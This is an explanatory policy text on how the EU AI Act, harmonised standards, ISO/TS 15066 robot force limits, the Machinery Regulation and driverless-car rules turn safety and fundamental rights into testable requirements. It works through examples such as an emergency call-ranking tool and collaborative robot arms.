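A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. A provider can claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, such as showing a commander where casualties are without ranking them, but never if the system profiles people. Providers also can't avoid the classification by splitting a product into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

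### What the provider must do before selling

Article 9 requires a risk-management process much like the one in Guide 51, extended to fundamental rights and repeated throughout the system's life. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Article 9 lists risk-reduction measures in the same order of preference as Guide 51, but adds training for deployers to the information they receive.

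Slurred speech is one hazard for the call-ranking tool. A stroke can sound like drunkenness, and a model trained on past calls may score both low. Overreliance is a foreseeable misuse. On the night of a storm, staff may trust the scores completely and leave the lowest-ranked callers waiting. The company could train the model on more recordings of people having strokes as a design measure, and add a control that connects every caller to a person within three minutes, whatever the score.

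The provider must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. Suppose the provider decides that the tool may put no more than one in 200 life-threatening calls in the bottom half of the queue. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to test the tool on about 600 recorded life-threatening calls and find no such errors. In a region with 5,000 life-threatening calls a year, the tool could still wrongly delay 25 callers and meet the threshold.

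Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but it sets no threshold and does not specify who makes that judgement. Twenty-five delays might be a good result if a first-come, first-served queue would have caused more, but would look worse if one extra operator on the night shift could have prevented them all. Staffing falls largely outside the provider's analysis, because Article 9 covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce.

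For emergency-call systems, as for most uses in Annex III, the provider itself assesses whether the system meets the Act's requirements, so no outside body has to review its choice of threshold before the sale. A market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products already on sale, may not see the threshold until after a complaint or a death.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy deployers can expect, the foreseeable circumstances that create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups. The company would therefore have to disclose that its tool is less accurate for slurred speech, and the control room could check this against its own mix of callers.

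Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. A ranked queue makes this difficult because staff hear the callers at the top. The most dangerous error is ranking a dying caller at the bottom, and staff can't override that ranking if they don't know about the call. The three-minute limit helps with this, and having staff listen to a random sample of low-ranked calls would also help.

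### What the control room must do

Article 26 contains the proper-use rule for deployers. The control room must take technical and organisational measures to use the tool according to its instructions, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

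These duties depend heavily on how well the provider wrote the instructions. An inspector could check the logs against an instruction such as "A supervisor listens to 20 low-ranked calls per shift", but would have little to check if the instruction were only "Monitor the system appropriately".

Since the control room is a public body, it must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before first using the tool. The assessment has six parts:

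- how the control room will use the tool;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the control room will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The control room then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results but doesn't need approval. Article 27 doesn't set a level at which a risk to a right becomes too great. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, lets deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments. It also has the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, prepare a template questionnaire.

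### When a deployer changes the purpose

The provider sets an AI system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer legally becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not previously high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a control room that bought transcription software and began using its keywords to rank emergency calls would take on the provider's duties, including risk management, testing and technical documentation.

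Under the Digital Omnibus, the original supplier would normally have to help the control room by handing over documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the supplier clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the product terms could therefore leave the control room with all of a provider's duties but without the documents it needs to meet them.

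A change from one high-risk purpose to another is harder to classify. For example, the control room might use the urgency scores to decide which call-takers perform badly. Evaluating workers is a separate high-risk use, and the provider never tested the tool for it. The control room becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change to the system. Managers who only copy the scores into a spreadsheet could argue that they have not changed the system, but they would probably still breach the duty to follow the instructions.

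### When a caller dies

A man having a stroke calls 112. The tool classifies his slurred speech as drunkenness and ranks his call near the bottom of the queue, the three-minute limit fails, and he dies before an ambulance arrives. The death is a "serious incident" under Article 3(49) if the tool led to it directly or indirectly. The control room must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report the death as soon as it establishes or suspects a causal link between the tool and the death, and no later than ten days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident.

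Causation would be hard to establish, because many people who call an ambulance die even when help arrives quickly. But a suspected link is enough to trigger the report, and the logs would record when the man called, how the tool scored him and which later callers were placed ahead of him. The provider then has to investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, such as by retraining the model. The market surveillance authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

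The deadlines depend on which interest the incident harmed, and the provider's risk analysis under Article 9 does not cover some of these interests.

| Interest | Named in Article 9 risk analysis | Latest date to report a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes, as health and safety | 10 days |
| Health | Yes | 15 days |
| Fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days; 2 days for a widespread infringement |
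| Property | No | 15 days |
| Environment | No | 15 days |
| Operation of critical infrastructure | No | 2 days, if the disruption is serious and irreversible |

If the tool ranks a call about a chemical leak too low and the chemical poisons a river, the provider must report the serious environmental harm, even though Article 9 did not expressly require it to look for that risk. A careful provider could partly close this gap by treating property and environmental protection as rights, since the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights covers both.

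When the tool also counts as a medical device, the manufacturer reports deaths and injuries under medical-device law and uses Article 73 only for breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the European Commission describes the reporting duty as an early-warning system and a way to hold providers accountable. The early warning will work only if control rooms notice the errors, but a death from a stroke at home may look like bad luck to anyone who hasn't read the queue log.

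### The mind and the environment

The incident definition covers serious harm to health but, like Guide 51, does not mention the mind, so distress short of illness probably falls outside it. Annex III covers some mental health emergencies, because under the European Commission's classification a chatbot that triages people contacting a mental health crisis service is high-risk. For most other systems, the main protection against psychological harm is Article 5's list of prohibited practices.

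Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A similar ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

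The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices include psychological harm alongside physical and financial harm. Whether a harm is significant depends on factors such as its severity, duration, reversibility and accumulation, and the person's vulnerability. The Commission sets no clinical score or minimum duration. To apply the ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to connect a technique to a distorted decision and that decision to a harm. The ban would not cover a chatbot that makes people miserable without changing what they decide.

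From 2 December 2026, Article 5 also prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus gives lasting psychological harm as one reason for the change, but a regulator doesn't have to prove harm to any particular victim, which makes this ban easier to test. A provider breaks the rule if generating such images is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the rule if the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against them, taking foreseeable misuse into account.

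An inspector can check much of this by trying to produce the images, or safe stand-ins for them. The preamble to the amendments lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the result or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Lawmakers made the protected interest testable here by banning a specific output, a method that would be much harder to use for loneliness or dependence.

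The Act protects the environment less strongly. Apart from incident reports and some energy documentation for general-purpose models, it addresses the environment mainly in Article 95, which has the AI Office and member states encourage voluntary codes of conduct. These codes can cover energy-efficient programming and ways to assess and reduce a system's environmental impact, with clear objectives and performance indicators. The company behind the call-ranking tool could sign one and commit to an energy limit per call, but if it doesn't sign, an inspector can't enforce any environmental requirement under Article 95.

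### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in the Digital Omnibus because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments were published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

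| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5, including manipulation |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other parts of the Act, including Article 73 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, including emergency calls |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
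| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 73's duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2026. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in one of the postponed sections. A provider could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027. A regulator might well resist that reading, because it would leave the duty without effect for 16 months.

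Older systems have longer to comply. If the company sells its first copy before December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Because the tool is for public authorities, the company and the control room must still comply by August 2030. Until then, the company has a reason not to redesign the tool, even if a redesign would make it safer.

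The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticises the reform from the opposite direction in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are more cosmetic than real, so the EU has mainly delayed the problem. The changes are largely cosmetic for the call-ranking tool, whose provider will face nearly the same duties as before, although smaller companies get simpler paperwork. Some manufacturers gain more, because machinery moves to its own regulation and the Commission can limit duties under the Act where other product laws protect people equally well.

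### What the standards are to supply

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. These come from CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations whose members are national standards bodies and committees. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but then they have to demonstrate compliance themselves.

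In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the harmonised standards by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed that date too. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, one standard had appeared by then and the rest were still in development.

That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation that helps providers show compliance with Article 17. That article requires providers to have written procedures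 for, such as, design control, testing, data management and incident reporting, and to set out clearly the responsibilities of managers and staff.

Using EN 18286, an auditor could ask the company who may change the tool's urgency threshold, who approved the last change and where the test results are. The company could answer all three well and still have chosen a bad threshold.

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, comes closer to that choice. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*, the draft applies the usual steps, from identifying hazards to monitoring the controls, to fundamental rights as well as health and safety. DIN, the German standards institute, adds on its project page *AI Risk Management* that providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but that the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".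 ISO took the same approach to medical devices.

Under the draft, the company would at least have to write down its limit of one in 200 and apply it consistently. The draft also explicitly excludes risks to the organisation itself, so the company could not count a lost contract as the harm and a delayed ambulance as merely its cause. This focus on people may help explain why the European committee chose to write its own text. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the committee declined to develop the risk-management standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context.

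National bodies set different deadlines for comments on prEN 18228. The Finnish consultation closed on 9 July 2026, according to the standards association SFS (2026), and the German one ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The committee must still address the responses, and the Commission must cite the final text before providers who follow it gain any legal presumption.

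### Whether standards bodies should decide about rights

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this arrangement, arguing that private standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making and that the European Parliament has no binding veto over their work. Engineers on a standards committee can measure how hard a door closes on a hand, but they have no special authority to decide how much discrimination is tolerable.

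A related objection is that rights cannot be traded off like injury rates. A safety engineer adds up injuries and tries to lower the total, so a measure that prevents ten injuries and causes one is worthwhile. But a right belongs to each person separately, and a benefit to other people doesn't compensate someone whose right a system violates.

The two approaches diverge on the call-ranking tool. Suppose 500 of the region's 5,000 life-threatening calls come from people who speak the local language as a second language. Under the old first-come, first-served queue, 45 first-language callers and five second-language callers, 1% of each group, waited dangerously long. With the tool, 18 first-language callers and seven second-language callers do. The total falls from 50 to 25, which meets the company's limit of one in 200, but second-language callers are worse off than before.

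A provider that takes the Charter's ban on discrimination seriously has to ask why seven people in the smaller group should wait when only five did before. That question leads to a better design, in which the tool leaves second-language callers in their old places. If the two groups did not compete for the same operators, the total would then fall to 23. A provider that looked only at the total would have no reason to look for this design once it had met its threshold.

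Defenders of standards can reply that the law also weighs rights against other interests. The Charter allows limits on most rights if they are provided for by law, necessary and proportionate, and a practice that disadvantages one group can be lawful if it is sufficiently justified. Someone also has to choose an error rate, because no call-ranking tool will be perfect for every accent. This reply seems correct, but it answers only the strongest version of the objection. The necessity requirement means that the provider has to look for a less harmful alternative, and a single limit on total errors lets it comply without looking for one.

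The Commission keeps several controls over the process. When it requested the standards, it told CEN and CENELEC to bring in expertise on fundamental rights. It decides whether to cite each finished standard, and under Article 41 it can write its own "common specifications" if the standards don't adequately address fundamental rights. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard, but the Commission decides how to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can interpret harmonised standards, which it has treated as part of EU law since a 2016 case about building materials.

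The standards bodies say that participation in their work is open. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the start. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) stresses that the public enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders.

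To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft standard could skip the final vote if the enquiry went well, and that the committee would then address the comments in the next version. A disability organisation could therefore report a serious flaw on time and still see it in the published standard. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the measures also included small drafting groups of experts who were already active. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, but they cover the first generation of standards, which providers will build their systems around.

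The draft on risk management also changes the dispute. Critics feared that a private committee would decide how much risk to a right is acceptable, but the committee has left that level open. If the final text keeps that approach, each provider will set the level, and providers have a financial interest in where it is set. A standard could leave the level open and still require the provider to set a separate criterion for each affected group, explain it, and give it to the deployer. The control room would then know about the seven second-language callers before buying the tool.

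## Robots that share space with people: physical integrity as a limit on force and speed

The draft European standard on AI risk management leaves each provider to choose how much risk is acceptable, but engineers have agreed on numerical limits for industrial robots that work beside people. In 2016, ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that expresses the requirement not to injure people as a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. An integrator, the company that sets up a robot for a particular job, can convert those figures into a speed limit for the arm, and an inspector can check the result with a force gauge.

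ISO/TS 15066 covers four ways for people and robots to share a workspace, according to *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). The robot can stop when someone comes in, let a worker guide it by hand, or adjust its speed to a person's distance. Under the fourth method, power and force limiting, a moving robot may touch someone as long as the contact stays within the limits.

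In 2025, ISO added this method to ISO 10218-2, its main standard for industrial robot installations. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the calculation moved into an annex unchanged. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes that annex as informative, meaning it offers guidance. An integrator may therefore use other figures, but would probably have to defend them after an accident.

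The new edition also stopped calling robots "collaborative" and now uses the term only for applications, since an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper may be dangerous with a screwdriver.

### The volunteers behind the limits

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) reported in *Kollaborierende Roboter*. Germany's statutory accident insurers funded the study through their umbrella body, DGUV. The force limits also draw on the insurers' earlier recommendations.

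DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises the study, in which researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers, at 29 points on the body. They held each point still with a test jig, as DGUV's *Pain threshold map* explains, and pressed a probe against it with steadily increasing force to find the lowest pressure the volunteer found painful. A film on the probe recorded the pressure. Three rounds produced 12,047 measurements and only 16 bruises, so in healthy people pain usually seems to come before visible damage.

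Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the pad of the index finger on the weaker hand, the median volunteer felt pain at 58 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 6 kg object. A tenth of the volunteers felt it at 35 N or less, and another tenth only at 102 N or more. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference within the range tested.

ISO/TS 15066 sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the recorded pain thresholds, so about three in four volunteers felt pain at or below the limit. A robot pressing right at the limit would therefore hurt most people, probably only slightly, although people often describe the specification as ruling out pain.

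The study included no children, nobody over 66 and no one who was ill, and DGUV warns that the results cannot readily be transferred to sick people. Later research has done little to fill these gaps:

- Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men.
- Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 healthy men.
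- *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* covers 37 adults aged 19 to 32.
- *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* covers 11 men, because the funder asked the researchers to exclude differences between the sexes.

Limits measured at 29 points also do not cover the whole body. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* reports that pain thresholds vary substantially even within small areas, so a limit measured at one point on the forearm may be wrong a few centimetres away.

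### From a force to a speed

A robot's controller can limit the arm's speed, but it can't directly set the force of a future collision. ISO/TS 15066 relates speed to force with a simple model that treats the robot and the body part as two masses and the soft tissue between them as a spring.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the robot relative to the body part at first contact | m/s |
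| F | Highest force the specification permits on that body region | N |
| k | Stiffness of the body region, treated as a spring | N/m |
| m_H | Effective mass of the body part, meaning the mass that takes part in the collision | kg |
| m_R | Effective mass of the robot at the point of contact | kg |
| μ | Reduced mass, which combines the two masses | kg |

Zanella and colleagues show how to derive the energy that goes into the tissue when a robot hits a body part at rest. The tissue compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. The compression, and with it the force, is greatest at that moment. Conservation of momentum gives the shared speed. Subtracting the kinetic energy of the two bodies at that speed from the robot's original kinetic energy leaves ½μv², which is the energy that has gone into the tissue. Here v is the robot's speed before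 contact and μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R), where m_H and m_R are the masses of the body part and the robot.

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the energy of impact equal to the most the tissue may absorb gives

½μv² = F²/2k, and therefore v = F/√(μk).

It makes no difference whether the two bodies then bounce apart, because the force has already peaked.

For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gives a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, an effective mass of 40 kg and a limit of 140 N for sustained contact. Tissue tolerates brief loads better, so the limit doubles to 280 N for contacts shorter than half a second. If the robot's effective mass is 15 kg, the reduced mass is μ = 1/(1/40 + 1/15) = 10.9 kg, and the maximum speed is v = 280/√(10.9 × 25,000) = 0.54 m/s, a slow walking pace. At that speed the robot has about 2.2 joules of kinetic energy, of which 1.6 go into compressing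 the chest. The rest remains as movement of the robot and the person.

A hand is three times as stiff as a chest but has an effective mass of only 0.6 kg, so a robot knocks a free hand aside before much energy enters it. A hand flat on a table can't move away. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's formula does not explicitly cover a trapped body part, and they recommend treating m_H as infinite, which makes μ equal to the robot's mass.

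| Contact with a 15 kg robot | F | k | μ | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back | 280 N | 25,000 N/m | 10.9 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Hand in open space | 280 N | 75,000 N/m | 0.58 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand against a table | 280 N | 75,000 N/m | 15 kg | 0.26 m/s |

In the table, the limit for a free hand is five times the limit for a trapped one. After half a second, the lower limit of 140 N applies to the trapped hand, so the robot must also stop pushing. An integrator who can't rule out a trapped hand on part of the arm's path must limit the arm to 0.26 m/s there or redesign the workstation so that there is nothing to trap a hand against.

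### Weak points in the calculation

The robot's effective mass is the least certain input. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load counts as 15 kg. The true value changes with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. If it were 25 kg, the speed calculated as safe, 0.54 m/s, would produce about 330 N on the chest. If it were 5 kg, the robot could safely move at 0.84 m/s. Zanella and colleagues describe the estimate as often too cautious but potentially unsafe in some postures, while *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that the simple method breaks the force limits for heavy robots.

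Contact area also affects the permitted speed, because the robot must stay within the pressure limit. When pressure is the stricter limit, halving the contact area halves the permitted speed. A bracket sticking out of a gripper can therefore reduce the permitted speed more than several kilograms of extra load would.

Padding, by contrast, raises the speed limit. A pad as soft as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the chest limit from 0.54 to about 0.76 m/s, if the impact did not fully compress the pad. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports collision tests in which a version of the formula that accounted for the softness of the robot's skin was generally more accurate for padded robots than the original.

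### Pain or injury as the criterion

Critics have long considered the onset of pain too strict a limit. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) described a German institute that was hitting volunteers with robots to find "meaningful limit values", because a limit at the first sign of pain would restrict the force and pressure robots could apply. The permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force, so doubling the force limit would let the robot move twice as fast.

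Pain is still a good basis for the limit, partly because researchers can ethically test volunteers to the point of pain but not to the point of injury. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* also argues that pain is the first form of stress people notice when something presses on their tissue. A limit near the onset of pain therefore leaves a margin before injury. Han and colleagues measured both the onset of pain and the most pain people could bear, and a committee could in principle choose a limit between the two. It would then be deciding how much pain an employer may cause a worker to speed up production. For healthy adults at work, a limit close to the onset of pain seems the better choice.

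The argument is weaker for other people because it assumes that pain comes before injury. Someone who takes blood thinners may bruise before feeling much pain, and brittle bones or fragile skin also narrow the margin between pain and injury. A person with nerve damage may not feel a trapped finger and so not pull it away.

If a child's chest has an effective mass of 10 kg, and the adult values for force and stiffness are used, the permitted speed would rise from 0.54 to 0.72 m/s, because a lighter body recoils more easily. The model doesn't account for the child then falling over. An arm at the height of an adult's chest may also hit a child in the face.

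ISO avoids these questions by limiting the standard's scope. ISO 10218-2 does not cover medical robots, consumer products or service robots that the public can reach, and ISO (2025) also excludes hazards that arise when "the public or non-working adults have access", so the food robot in the Japanese example falls outside the standard. An inspector who used the chest limit to judge whether that robot could hit a diner too hard would be relying on a figure derived from healthy adults of working age.

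### When the robot has learned its movements

A conventional robot arm repeats a programmed path, so the integrator can list each place along it where the arm could hit or trap a person and measure the force there. A learned controller generates movements from camera images, and sometimes from spoken instructions, so nobody can list them all in advance. A robot that has learned to clear a workbench may reach across it by an untested route while holding a chisel that no one expected it to pick up.

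The physics of the collision stays the same, but the integrator no longer knows which body region the arm might hit, whether that region could be trapped, or how sharp the contact would be. A cautious integrator assumes the worst case everywhere, which limits the robot in the table to 0.26 m/s even when the nearest person is across the room.

Engineers can recover some of that speed by adding a separate safety layer. This simple conventional controller checks the arm's speed and its distance from people, and slows or stops the motors regardless of the learned controller's output. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes methods that monitor distance while people are far away and switch to force limits when they come close. Testers can check such a layer without predicting what the learned controller will do. But it protects people only from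 hazards it measures. A layer that measures only speed and distance won't detect the chisel, which can cut even when it moves slowly.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals with AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with control systems that must work correctly to keep people safe. It distinguishes AI that makes decisions inside a safety function, such as a vision model that decides whether a person is in the way, from AI that only performs the task and is separated well enough that it can't interfere with the safety function. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes:

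- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it under existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II:** those standards are not enough, but additional methods can make up the difference.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods does so.

When a robot arm has a learned controller and a conventional safety layer, the AI is outside the safety function, so the class of the learned controller matters much less. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to set requirements and add guidance and worked examples.

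### EU law on machines that keep learning

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It protects the health and safety of people and, where appropriate, domestic animals and property. Its environmental requirements apply only to a narrow group of machines.

The Regulation requires manufacturers to have an outside body assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before sale. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the provider of the emergency-call tool could assess its own product. If the learning system is built into a machine, the outside assessment covers only that system.

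The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a vision model that keeps learning in the factory. A manufacturer could argue that it does not cover a model trained once and then frozen, although most of the uncertainty about that model's behaviour comes from the original training.

Several of the requirements suit a learned controller with a separate safety layer. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. An inspector could test this last rule by trying to raise the speed limit from the operator's panel.

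Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes and leaves the driver no record of why. The recording requirement should help a national authority investigate such an accident, but it would not help the driver directly, because the data may be used only to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies.

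Ståhl and Romani object mainly to the Digital Omnibus, which took machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council instead told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU (2026) explains that the two laws might otherwise overlap. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can show conformity through standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani argue, however, that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

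Their description of a two-year "limbo" is only partly fair. The AI Act's own rules for AI in regulated products also start on 2 August 2028, so machinery has not lost any earlier protection by moving. But the AI Act's rules would have applied automatically, while the new ones depend on the Commission finishing its work on time. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, also concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

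### Humanoid robots that fall

As a last resort, the safety layer for a robot arm bolted to the floor can simply cut the power, and brakes will hold the joints still. A two-legged robot needs its motors to keep its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on the person the stop was supposed to protect.

A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 80 cm in a fall releases about 470 joules, about 300 times the 1.6 joules that the chest may absorb in the earlier example. Most of that energy might go into the floor, but even 1% of it would be about three times the limit.

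ISO 10218-2 does not cover hazards from the movement of robots on mobile platforms. ISO's robotics committee has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", including legged robots.

The Machinery Regulation already requires that a machine be stable enough not to overturn or fall, and that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and may trigger protective movements where necessary. On an ordinary reading, a humanoid robot that collapses onto a worker when someone presses the emergency stop breaks these rules. But the Regulation accepts that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, in which case the design must come as close as possible.

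A manufacturer could make the robot crouch or sit down before the power goes off. The balance controller then becomes part of the safety function, because people depend on it during the stop. If the controller is learned, the manufacturer can no longer keep the AI separate from the safety function, and has to show that the controller will work when something else has already gone wrong. Brakes that lock the knees would depend less on software, though a stiff robot can still topple. The simplest protection is to keep people farther away than the robot is tall, but this prevents them from sharing its space.

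### Psychological stress beside a machine

A robot can stay within every force limit and still frighten the person next to it. Unlike most of the binding texts compared earlier, the Machinery Regulation explicitly requires manufacturers to eliminate the "physical and psychological stress" that operators face under the intended conditions of use, or reduce it to the minimum possible. When designing protection against moving parts, manufacturers must also consider the stress that interacting with a machine may cause, including where people and machines share a space without working together.

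The European Union set no threshold for stress, but some of its design principles are specific enough to check. Manufacturers should avoid machine-determined work rates and monitoring tasks that require long concentration. Where relevant, self-evolving machines should also communicate what they are going to do, and why, in a way operators understand.

Suppose a robot passes parts to a worker on an assembly line. An inspector can check whether the worker can pause the robot without penalty and whether a light or sound announces each movement. The inspector can also compare a measured force on the chest with the 280 N limit. But there is no agreed way to measure the worker's mental stress, so a manufacturer who has followed the design principles can say that the remaining stress is the minimum possible, and the inspector would have difficulty disproving this.

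## Driverless cars: how safe is safe enough for human life

Standards for industrial robots protect workers by limiting how hard a machine may hit them, but cars have too much energy for such a limit to work. A two-tonne car at 30 miles per hour has about 180,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than 100,000 times what the chest may absorb in the robot example. Rules for cars therefore have to limit how often cars hit people. Since nobody expects these collisions to fall to zero, lawmakers need some way to say how many deaths and injuries are acceptable.

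The question is most pressing for automated driving systems, which do all the driving without a person watching the road. Driver-assistance systems still need an attentive person, and the main concern with them is misuse.

### Three criteria for the same car

Before a 2022 report on driverless cars, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed three possible safety standards. The cars could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the UK Department for Transport's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who responded agreed the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

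Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles that aim for driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without driverless cars. A careful driver is a higher standard than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

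The United Nations rules on automated driving require systems to meet the careful-driver standard and to be free from unreasonable risk, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. A risk can be judged unreasonable without comparing the system to human drivers. The US vehicle safety statute uses the same phrase. Regulators there apply it mainly when they investigate defects in cars already on the road, as the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) points out.

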